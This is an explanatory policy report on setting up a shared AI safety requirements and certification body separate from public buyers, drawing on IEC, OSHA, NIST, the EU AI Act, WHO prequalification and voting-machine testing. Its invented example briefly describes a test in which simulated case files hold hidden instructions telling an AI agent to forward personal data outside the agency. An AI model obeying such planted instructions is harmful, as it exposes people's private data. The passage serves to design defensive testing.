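# How to design a common AI safety standards and certification body that is separate from the buyers

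## Who writes the requirements, who tests and who buys

A shared AI safety requirements body is an organisation that writes safety requirements for AI systems for several buyers and specifies how to test for them, but buys no systems. A requirement is something that a system, or the company that makes it, must do or achieve to be acceptable. The buyers are mostly public agencies and central purchasing offices. The vendors are the companies that develop or sell the systems. These systems now include AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as processing an application or booking a flight, with little human prompting.

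Most American cities buy their AI rather than build it. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes San Antonio's experience of evaluating these products on its own. Royall led the city's team for evaluating new technology, which ran nearly 30 pilots of AI cameras, chatbots for residents and tools for procurement staff. Classification software that vendors had trained on closed campuses in distant cities often failed on San Antonio's streets. The team wrote what it had learned into the city's purchasing requirements, but found that one city had too little market power to enforce them. Royall contrasts this with buying water treatment chemicals or emergency equipment, where a federal agency or recognised standards body typically writes the standard and an independent laboratory tests the product before the city buys it.

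### Five jobs and a kettle

A purchase of that kind involves five jobs: writing the requirements, specifying the tests, running the tests, accrediting the testers (formally confirming that they are competent and impartial) and buying. An electric kettle is a good example of how these jobs are separated.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, writes both the requirements and the tests. Its standard for appliances that heat liquids (IEC, 2024) covers rice cookers, yoghurt makers and kettles of up to 10 litres. The requirements include limits on surface temperature and a minimum strength for kettle handles. The tests include a spillage test, in which laboratories must now use a salt solution on kettles instead of the liquid they used before. Although the requirements and tests are in the same document, they are separate pieces of work,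 so a committee can change the test liquid without changing how safe a kettle has to be.

A laboratory then tests a sample of the kettle and writes a report, and a certification body issues a certificate based on it. *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*, from the IEC's arm for this work, IECEE, describes a scheme in which certifiers in participating countries accept one another's test reports and certificates. A manufacturer therefore comes closer to testing once and selling everywhere. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) explains that certifiers can accept each other's documents because the member laboratories and certifiers assess each other's competence. The shops and wholesalers that buy the kettles can ask for the certificate and the report, so they don't need their own laboratory.

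The United States divides the work differently for electrical equipment in workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, does not develop the test standards, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Organisations such as the American National Standards Institute publish many of them, and private laboratories test and certify the products. OSHA recognises the laboratories. It assesses them on site, audits them regularly and requires them to apply for renewal every five years. Each laboratory must be completely independent of both the manufacturers and the employers who use the equipment.

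OSHA has no authority over manufacturers. It requires employers to use certain types of equipment only if they are certified, and manufacturers seek certification because nearly all their customers are employers. Public agencies that buy AI are in a somewhat similar position, since they cannot order a vendor to do anything but can agree on what they will accept. They have less leverage, though, because OSHA can fine employers who ignore the rule, while a handful of agencies acting by agreement cannot impose fines and make up a smaller share of the market.

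### What a certificate adds to a test result

The vocabulary of this field is old and fairly settled. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the main terms, based on the international definitions. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets a requirement, whether by testing, inspection or an audit of records. A test determines one or more characteristics of a product by a specified procedure and ends in a report. The report does not establish that the product is acceptable. Someone must still review the evidence, decide whether it shows that the product meets the requirement, and, if so, issue a statement that it does. The statement is called a supplier's declaration if the vendor issues it, and a certification if a body independent of both maker and user issues it.

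In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it and that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Before anyone could base a certificate on that result, somebody would have to write a requirement that set the acceptable score. For dual-use chemistry, it is not obvious whether a buyer should want a high score or a low one.

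A certificate also covers only what its standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot that passes a standard covering the cord but not the heating element has not been shown to be electrically safe. They advise writing requirements in terms of performance where possible. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, whereas a design standard that prescribes copper of a given gauge rules out a steel pipe that might work as well.

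Some standards apply to how an organisation manages itself rather than to its products. They cover who is responsible for what, how staff record decisions and what happens when something goes wrong. ISO 9001, on quality management, is the familiar example. An auditor who certifies a kettle factory against a management standard confirms that the factory has procedures for controlling quality, but does not test the kettles. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI certificate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and others now hold, is of this kind. As CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A management certificate is still worth having, since a careless company can pass one good test by luck. But a buyer whose contract asks only for "AI certification" will probably get a management certificate, even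 if they wanted the product itself tested.

Accreditation bodies, usually one for each country, accredit the certifiers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes standards for most industries outside electrical engineering, neither certifies companies nor accredits certifiers, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. Accreditation is optional in many fields, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one. The accreditation bodies' world organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began full operations on 1 January 2026 and brought together the work of two older organisations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). With no further level of accreditation above them, accreditation bodies attest to their own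 compliance with the standard that governs them, and staff from similar bodies check one another's work.

### The organisations already in the field

A joint committee of ISO and IEC writes their AI standards. These are voluntary consensus standards, which means that members agree on them through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, and nobody has to use one unless a law or contract requires it. The European counterparts are two committees known jointly as CEN-CENELEC. In July 2026 they published the first European standard meant to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. According to CEPA, companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply once the European Commission formally recognises it.

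In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, develops methods for measuring what leading AI models can do and how secure they are. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full order. Most documents about the center use the older name. The center is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

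The UK AI Security Institute is one of several AI safety and security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and publish guidance on their risks. They write documents that look like standards, but they are not standards bodies and their guidance does not go through a consensus process.

The General Services Administration (GSA) does central purchasing for the US federal government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the agreement that GSA signed with CAISI in March 2026. CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating AI systems on USAi, the platform through which GSA offers such systems to agencies, and the agencies will get tools to measure performance for their own purposes after deployment. One arm of government therefore specifies tests while another buys, which is close to the division of labour that a shared body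 would make permanent. But the agreement does not create a common requirement that vendors must pass. Industry has separately proposed a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### Three objections to adding another body

The obvious objection to a new body is that it will repeat the work of the many organisations already active. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that few companies adopt the international ones. This was partly because industry groups and government institutes publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often serve the same purpose as a formal standard. CEPA expects vendors to adopt both the ISO and the European standards, an expense that large firms can afford but small ones may not. Roberts and Ziosi do see room for newer institutions to write the detailed technical specifications that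 the established bodies are too slow to produce. Their case study was bias in language models, which they do not present as representative of every safety question, but their finding suggests that a shared body should be able to name the gap it fills.

People also worry about scope creep, the gradual addition of aims, systems or requirements beyond those the body was set up to handle. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes security guidelines, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, searches for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and representing American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. A national government may have good reasons to keep these tasks together, and the list alone is not evidence that the center's scope crept. But such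 a list would cause problems for a body shared by several buyers, because an agency that joined for the security tests would also be paying for trade diplomacy and would have a reason to leave.

The remaining objection is that vendors and the public may discount a test set by buyers. A purchasing team that has spent months choosing a system would like it to pass, and a vendor that lost the contract may suspect that the team wrote the test around the winner. OSHA's rule that laboratories be independent of employers reflects the same concern, but it covers who runs the tests and leaves open who may write them. Carnahan and Phelps list purchasing agencies among the organisations that can own a whole certification scheme, so a test set by buyers is neither unheard of nor improper.

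Separating the tester from the buyer does not guarantee independence either. CAISI buys nothing, yet the Associated Press (AP) reported in November 2026 that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office and that it had stopped publishing its research. Critics told the AP they feared that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. However, NIST is taking public comment until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a user. In the private market, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. This is overstated because government institutes also test models, but those institutes depend largely on the companies' cooperation.

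The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Evaluating agents is even harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake made along the way. Tests that circulate widely also become less reliable, because models come to fit them. Scale therefore kept DualChem's data out of circulation, making it a held-out test.

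### An invented case

Suppose six public agencies want to buy AI agents: two city governments, a hospital group, a tax office, a benefits agency and a transport authority. The case and its numbers are invented. The agents would read letters and case files, fill in forms and send messages in the agency's name. Ten vendors offer them. Three are large companies that already hold management certificates, and seven are small firms for which each additional audit is a significant expense.

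The six agencies set up a requirements body. It writes a baseline, the set of requirements that all six accept, and specifies the tests. Outside testers run the tests. Each agency keeps its own budget, signs its own contracts and may require more than the baseline when its work needs it.

One requirement in this invented baseline might be that an agent sends no personal data outside the agency unless a named official has approved it. The matching test could use 200 simulated case files, some containing hidden instructions to forward the file to an outside address, and the tester would read the full record of what the agent did at each step. If one vendor's agent leaks data in 3 of the 200 cases, the tester reports that result, and the body decides whether to certify the agent by comparing the result with a limit it must have written down beforehand. The benefits agency, which holds the most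 sensitive files, may well want a lower limit than the transport authority does.

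## Deciding whether requirements should be set apart from purchasing

The six agencies in the invented case chose to have a separate body write their requirements. Each agency could instead have written its own, the largest could have written them for all six, or the agencies could have asked the legislature to set them by law.

### Four possible authors

An agency that writes its own requirements knows how its staff will use the system. The benefits agency knows which letters contain medical details, and it can change a requirement within days if an agent mishandles one of those letters. If a requirement turns out to be bad, everybody knows who wrote it. The drawback is that agencies duplicate each other's work. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, described the usual pattern as isolated pilots, with many agencies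 repeatedly solving the same problems in different ways. A single buyer may also lack the market power to insist on its requirements, as San Antonio found.

A lead buyer can reduce both problems by testing once and negotiating once for everybody. GSA does this through USAi, which it launched in August 2025. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 federal agencies were using the platform by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. GSA was already testing models before it signed its agreement with CAISI. FedScoop reported in 2025 that a model had to go through three evaluations before agencies could try it, which covered safety (such as whether it produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how it responds when testers try to make it misbehave.

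Buying together also lowers prices. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* describes OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates with software companies as if the federal government were a single customer. Some of its agreements temporarily cut prices by 70 to 90 percent. Royall wants cities to do something similar through cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy from one competitively awarded contract. The contract would contain shared performance standards, and a vendor that met them could sell to many cities at once.

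However, a lead buyer has interests of its own. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* reports that GSA now charges agencies a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. Recovering costs is reasonable, but an office that depends on user fees has some reason to admit the models users ask for. There is no evidence that GSA has lowered its standards as a result. A lead buyer will also tend to write requirements for its own work, so those from the invented tax office might suit the hospital group badly.

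An independent body doesn't have to sign a contract or fill a platform with products. It can also hire specialists who wouldn't have enough work at a single agency. These specialists are scarce. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. Six agencies competing to hire them would probably do worse than one employer.

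Only a legislature can bind unwilling buyers, but legislation is slow and AI products change quickly. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, says that even the older federal process, in which standards bodies and the White House reviewed a technology before agencies used it, took two to three years. GSA now runs pilots first and gives the results to the standards bodies, ExecutiveGov reports. A statute is therefore better suited to creating a duty or a body than to setting the details of a test.

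### The argument against regulating by contract

The most developed argument for taking this work away from buyers comes from Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law at the University of Bristol. In *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* and in evidence to the UK Parliament from October 2022, he attacks what he calls "AI regulation by contract", which means relying on purchasing contracts instead of legislation to keep the public sector's AI safe and lawful.

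He argues that this works only if the obligations in the contract are clear, somebody can enforce them, and the public sector has people who can write and monitor them. He finds that Britain fell short on all three. Under the government's guidelines, buyers were supposed to deal with flaws and bias in their data before going to market, with data architects and data scientists leading the work. Most purchasing offices had no such staff, and the civil service had close to 4,000 vacancies in data and technology roles at the time.

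The government's remedy was a list of screened suppliers from whom an agency could buy AI services, including help working out what it needed. It first advertised the list as worth £90 million and later revised this to £200 million, to be spent over 42 months. Sanchez-Graells thinks this arrangement weakens buyers further. Several agencies can end up paying for the same expertise, and much of what the consultants learn leaves with them. A firm that advises on one purchase may also be selling a system in the next.

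Public buyers also lack independence, which better training would not fix. As Sanchez-Graells points out, a public buyer that checks a system is assessing something it wants to use. He also thinks that officials find AI politically hard to refuse, because it is supposed to save money and looks modern.

He proposes an AI in the Public Sector Authority, created by law and independent of both ministers and industry. Parliament would set minimum requirements, for example on data governance and on assessing a system's effects before use. Detailed statutory guidance would follow, and contracts would incorporate it by reference. The authority would approve technical standards before public bodies relied on them, and would write its own where none was good enough. It would also have to approve every public project to develop, buy or deploy AI. This requirement would narrow over time, as the authority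 could exempt whole classes of well-understood uses and agencies that had proved their competence.

Sanchez-Graells replies that critics who doubt one authority would have the skill or independence for this job should doubt even more that hundreds of purchasing offices do. This is persuasive about skill, since one organisation can gather experts more easily than hundreds can. It is weaker on other points, because a mistake by the authority would affect every buyer, whereas buyers deciding separately would make different mistakes. An understaffed authority with a veto would also hold up every project in the country.

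A body that six agencies set up by agreement would have only part of what he asks for, because it could write requirements but could not stop an agency from buying whatever it liked. He also sees limited value in outside certification if industry wrote the standards. A shared body would therefore need enough expertise to reject or rewrite an industry standard, or the agencies would be paying it to reissue the vendors' own rules.

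### How much is known about buyers' skills

Sanchez-Graells relies heavily on a report by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators. The forum held two workshops in autumn 2022 with 23 vendors and buyers of algorithmic systems. Some buyers struggled to recognise that a product they were buying contained an algorithm. Vendors complained that their competitors won contracts by quoting whichever performance measure looked best, and not all buyers knew which measure mattered. The industry had no common measures for comparing products. Vendors also held back technical details, partly because they feared that buyers would use them to rebuild the product.

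The sample is small, and Sanchez-Graells advises caution. The forum did not make clear how many of the buyers were public bodies. He assumes that public buyers know no more than private ones, which is plausible given the vacancies. Some of the systems were also simpler than modern AI, which he reasons buyers would find even harder to assess. The agents now on sale are certainly harder to assess than a scoring formula.

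More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) summarises a half-day workshop in March 2026 with vendors, purchasing staff, lawyers and risk managers. Participants said that buyers rarely ask for model cards, developers' descriptions of how a model performs and where it fails, largely because most purchasing staff cannot interpret them. They called vendors' disclosures largely inadequate. Vendors were also switching on AI features in products customers had already bought, sometimes without their knowledge. The workshop found growing interest in certifying individual products, as distinct from the organisations that make them.

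One half-day meeting cannot show how common these problems are. But techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, has little reason to exaggerate the failings of its members' disclosures. The two sets of workshops, held more than three years apart, make it likely that many buyers lack the skill to test what they buy. Neither set compared buyers with an independent body doing the same job, so the workshops are better evidence of the problem than of an independent body's ability to solve it.

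San Antonio is an exception because its team had seven years' experience finding faults in systems, and a cooperative contract would have given it the leverage it lacked without the need for a new body. The case for separation is therefore strongest for buyers who lack both skill and leverage, and for purchases where the buyer badly wants the product to pass.

### A measuring body and a purchasing body

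In March 2026, CAISI and GSA signed an agreement that divides the work without a new organisation or law. GSA said CAISI would help it choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and run hands-on tests in real federal work. GSA contributes the platform, the contracts and access to the agencies whose staff use the models. The two promised guidelines and checklists that any agency could use to assess AI tools for its own purposes.

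Under this arrangement, the measurement experts are outside the purchasing office, but that office still makes the decision. GSA can admit a model even if CAISI advises that the test is poor. GSA's draft contract terms separately gave the government a right to run its own evaluations, but FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not answer when asked what the scoring rubric would look like or whether the agencies would publish their assessments.

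They had published little of what they promised by the summer. In early June, NIST's list of the center's work included the agreement but no guidelines or checklist for buyers. The newer items were a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined and an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That month the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed one after four days, and his replacement resigned within months.

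*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, and the DualChem chemistry test followed in October. Neither of these related later efforts is a checklist for an agency choosing an assistant for its caseworkers. Palmer said in October that GSA handles testing so that agencies can "rapidly turn the key". The center may well be helping with that privately, but then agencies outside the federal government cannot see the tests or reuse them.

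GSA had reason to be more open. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in February that the agency owed the public some transparency about whether USAi was succeeding (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*, 2026). The six invented agencies could avoid this problem by writing down, before they start, which documents the body must publish and by when.

Another weakness, according to Transformer, is that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Its British counterpart has no regulatory powers either, but seems to have more influence, partly because it works closely with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. A separate body needs buyers who have committed to using its results, but it evidently does not need the power to compel them.

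### Medicines and voting machines

Two older schemes have kept requirements apart from purchasing for long enough to show what goes wrong.

The World Health Organization (WHO) began prequalifying vaccines in 1987 so that UNICEF and other United Nations agencies would know which ones were fit to buy. It added medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in 2001. A manufacturer submits its data, WHO's assessors review them, and inspectors visit the factory. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list. The scheme separates the buyers from WHO, which both sets the requirements and judges the products.

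The time prequalification takes varies. WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, for wide use in October 2021 and prequalified it eleven months later, in September 2022. The gap for the next one, R21, was under three months, from October to December 2023. Both intervals understate the whole process because they start from the recommendation, not the manufacturer's application. UNICEF could not buy either vaccine for routine programmes until WHO had prequalified it, and more children died with each month of delay.

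The scheme's best-known failure came in 2004, when WHO removed from the list several generic HIV medicines that patients were already taking. The manufacturers had hired outside laboratories to show that the generics acted in the body like the original drugs, and inspectors found that the studies did not meet the required standards. WHO had checked the paperwork before listing the medicines but had not examined the laboratories closely enough.

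The testing of American voting machines changed in a similar way. States and counties buy the machines, and until the 2000s an association of state election officials ran the national testing scheme. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which created the Election Assistance Commission. The commission accredits the laboratories, certifies the machines and adopts guidelines that NIST helps to draft. Federal law does not require buyers to follow the guidelines, but many states require some form of federal testing or certification.

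The commission opened its certification programme in January 2007 and issued its first certificate in February 2009. Updating the guidelines has taken even longer. From the end of 2010 to the end of 2014 the commission had too few members to vote because the Senate had not confirmed new ones, and a revision it had put out for comment in 2009 took effect only in 2015. It adopted a full rewrite, version 2.0, in February 2021 and certified the first system under that version in 2025. Counties can tolerate a four-year wait for the first product that meets a new requirement because they keep voting machines for a decade or more, but an AI vendor will have replaced its model many times in that period.

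### What separation costs

Critics of separation worry most that people who never deploy a system may test the wrong things, much as San Antonio's vendors had trained their software in the wrong places. WHO had this problem with vaccines that were safe and effective but did not suit the clinics that would give them. It now also checks whether a vaccine suits conditions in poorer countries' health services, including how much refrigerator space it takes up and how well it withstands heat.

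The voting scheme deals with distance by leaving part of the testing to the buyers. Many states run their own approval process after the federal one, and counties test their machines before each election. In 2007, California hired researchers to examine systems from three manufacturers. All the systems had passed the older national scheme, and the researchers found serious security flaws in every one. Local tests like these are worth having, but their cost reduces the savings that justified a shared scheme. The agreement between CAISI and GSA perhaps addresses distance most directly, since it provides for tests inside the agencies' own work.

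A body that does not pay for products may also require more than buyers will pay for. This happened to some extent with the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's computer security criteria of the 1980s, whose highest grades attracted few products and few customers. WHO limits this risk by publishing invitations for the kinds of product that international buyers need. A manufacturer whose product passes can expect a market, because UNICEF and the funds that finance vaccines require prequalification.

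Congress, by contrast, paid for much of the change in voting machines itself. The 2002 act gave states more than $3 billion to replace old equipment and improve how they ran elections. No comparable sum accompanied version 2.0, and the commission lets counties keep machines that it certified under earlier versions. This spares counties a bill they could not pay, but a better requirement can exist for years without making any election safer. Before the body adopts a requirement for AI agents, the buyers could either agree to pay for products that meet it or drop it.

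The last drawback of separation is that it makes blame harder to assign. Suppose a certified agent sends a claimant's medical file to a stranger. The agency can point to the certificate, the body can say it only wrote the test, and the tester can say it followed its instructions. techUK's workshop found that liability for AI remains almost entirely unresolved, and adding a requirements body and a tester will not make it simpler.

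Both older schemes handle this by stating what their approval does not cover. WHO's list carries a notice that a listing does not guarantee that a product is fit for a particular purpose, and WHO relies on the regulator in the producing country to keep monitoring the factory. The Election Assistance Commission certifies a specific version of a system, can withdraw the certificate, and leaves the conduct of elections to local officials. FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud services, likewise leaves each agency to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Sanchez-Graells's authority would find this harder, because a regulator that has approved a project can hardly deny responsibility for it.

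The hypothetical body could assign responsibility in advance. It would be responsible for whether the test measures the requirement, the tester for running the test properly, the vendor for supplying the version the tester examined, and the agency for choosing a system that suits the job and supervising it. A court might still assign responsibility differently, but each party would know what it was supposed to check.

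### How many buyers it takes

Whether a separate body saves money depends mainly on how many buyers share it. In an example with invented figures, testing one vendor's agent costs $100,000 and there are ten vendors, so an agency that tests every product once a year spends $1 million. The requirements body costs $5 million a year to run, half of what CAISI receives. The shared tests cost another $1 million, because each product is tested once for all buyers.

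Six agencies would spend $6 million a year whether they worked alone or shared, so sharing breaks even at six buyers and saves $1 million for each additional buyer.

But the agencies will want some tests of their own, for the reasons that California discovered. If each still spends 30% of its old testing budget, or $300,000, on local tests, joining saves it only $700,000. These savings must cover $6 million in shared costs, so sharing saves money only if at least nine agencies join (6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6). Six agencies would together spend $1.8 million a year more than if each worked alone.

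The result is sensitive to what the agencies would otherwise have done:

| What each agency would do alone | Buyers needed, no local tests | Buyers needed, 30% still spent locally |
|---|---|---|
| Test all ten products once a year | 6 | 9 |
| Test all ten products twice a year | 4 | 5 |
| Test only a shortlist of three, once a year | 20 | 29 |

Careful buyers today probably test only a shortlist, and on that assumption a shared body looks expensive. It looks cheaper if testing is frequent, and one test a year may be too few because vendors update their products often. The calculation also leaves out the vendors' own costs. Without sharing, ten vendors would go through 60 separate tests a year, which the seven small firms might be unable to afford. Many agencies currently test very little, so a shared body would be an added expense that they would have to justify by the failures it prevents.

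On these figures, six agencies that expect to test all ten products once a year and keep some local tests would have to find three more members or run the body for no more than $3.2 million a year. They could also ask the tax office to act as lead buyer. If its existing staff could take on the work for $2 million a year, the six would save $1.2 million a year compared with working alone. An independent body would cost each agency $500,000 a year more than that option, but the people writing its requirements would have no contract to award.

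## Checking what existing standards bodies already cover

A requirements body spends much of its budget on specialists who write requirements and work out how to test them. ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST have already done part of this work, and vendors have paid to comply with some of it. The new body should find out what it can reuse before drafting anything. Most AI standards are unfinished, so it also has to decide how long to wait for them.

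### From a list to a decision

The work starts with a list of existing standards, which can be short. Luxembourg's government publishes a two-page one, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). It lists 44 published standards and 48 in development at the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, and 18 published and 35 in development at JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. Of these 145 documents, 83 were still in development in July 2026. The total may include some double counting because JTC 21 can adopt international standards as its own. A requirements body would add guidance from NIST and the security institutes and note each document's edition and status.

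Next, someone finds the clause in the listed documents that is closest to each draft requirement. They have to read the clauses themselves because titles can mislead. A standard on "human oversight" might require the vendor to have an oversight policy, or it might require the product to stop when an official presses a button. For each clause, they record what it applies to, how strict it is, how a tester would check it and how it differs from the draft requirement.

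The body then has four options. If the clause is sufficient, the body adopts it by citing the clause and its edition. If the clause leaves choices open, the body writes a profile, which selects from existing standards, fixes the options and fills small gaps. For example, a standard may require an agent to keep logs but let the vendor decide how long to keep them, and the profile would set the period at two years. If a standard lacks something that other users would also want, the body can ask the committee to extend it. If none of these options works, the body writes a new requirement.

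The body should make writing a new requirement the hardest option, because specialists usually enjoy drafting more than reading other people's standards. It can require a written justification of about a page that names the closest existing clause, explains what would go wrong if the agencies relied on it, and sets a date for checking whether a standards body has filled the gap. The invented rule that an agent must not send personal data outside the agency without an official's approval would probably meet this test. Many standards tell a company to protect personal data, but a tester needs to know how many leaks in 200 case files are too many.

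### What ISO, JTC 21 and NIST offer

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, dates from December 2023. According to CEPA, it requires a company to set clear responsibilities, keep records, assess its AI risks and monitor performance. A requirements body could adopt most of that as it stands, but the standard sets no limit on how often a model may make a mistake or leak a file. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft hold the certificate for only parts of their AI operations. A buyer should check that those parts include the product on offer, and that the auditor followed ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers.

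JTC 21's programme comes closer to what a buyer of AI agents needs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas in which the committee must write standards for high-risk AI systems, which carry the heaviest duties of any systems the EU's AI Act allows. The areas are risk management, data quality, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively.

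By late 2026 the committee had finished only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, which came out in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The presumption does not cover the rules on accuracy or human oversight. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is mostly about how a company runs itself.

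The other standards that the Commission requested were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its publisher keeps up to date. Some can already be read in draft, including the one on risk management, which the German standards body issued for comment in May 2026 (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). A requirements body can borrow ideas from a draft but should not cite it in a contract, because the text may change.

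By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, on which most agents run. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption as standards. No title on Luxembourg's list of major standards mentions agents.

NIST's main offering is the AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023, which sorts a company's risk work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework is free, whereas ISO charges for most of its standards. It is voluntary and, as CEPA notes, NIST offers no certificate for following it. It works well as a checklist of topics, but a tester could not pass or fail a product against it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to remove the framework's references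 to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so a body that adopts any of the framework should cite a dated edition. CAISI, a center within NIST, does test how AI models behave, but nobody has settled how its work would fit with that of the authority that industry has proposed.

All three organisations therefore offer a lot of guidance on how a vendor should manage itself, but much less on what its agent may do.

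### Laws that favour existing standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 already requires US federal agencies to do a version of this check. They must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be illegal or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, applies this policy to both regulation and purchasing.

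The exception is wide. Under the circular, an agency can treat a consensus standard as impractical if it would not serve the agency's programme or would be less useful than another standard. An agency also does not have to wait for a standard to be developed if none exists. The main burden is writing down the reason, which is light but forces somebody to look for an alternative first.

The law binds only federal agencies, so the two cities and the hospital group in the invented case could ignore it. A requirements body that hopes to recruit federal members should take it into account, because each of those members might have to justify every requirement that departs from a consensus standard. If the body has already written down its reasons for those departures, the members can reuse them.

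Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that neglect fundamental rights or do not match the request. It can do so only if no suitable standard is already listed in the Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications gets the same legal presumption as it would from following a standard. Once a standard arrives, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

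That last rule is worth copying. If the shared body writes a requirement because a committee is late, the requirement should lapse when an adequate standard appears. Otherwise, vendors will have to satisfy both.

European law also limits how far JTC 21 can copy ISO. The Commission's decision allows European standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the AI Act's definitions, aims and obligations. This is a fair reason not to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but it still leaves vendors with two overlapping management standards.

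### What it costs to wait

The strongest argument against this checking is that the existing bodies are slow. The Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that work was behind schedule and, according to CEN-CENELEC, likely to finish in 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away, which the committee also missed.

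Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU then postponed them to leave time for the standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. According to the same update, it is unclear whether the delay covers public authorities that operate high-risk systems, so a European benefits agency should not assume that it has until December 2027.

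JTC 21 was not especially slow for a European standards committee. EN 18286 appeared 38 months after the Commission's first request, while the average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut that average to four years. The original deadline had allowed 23 months for all ten areas. The committee is also very large. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries arguing over working methods and who may take part.

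Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that vendors set the standards by default when public bodies are late. For example, if the law says a system must be sufficiently accurate and nobody has published a figure, the vendor picks one and documents it. When something goes wrong, the regulator or court has only that document to consult, so the vendor's choice gradually becomes what the law means.

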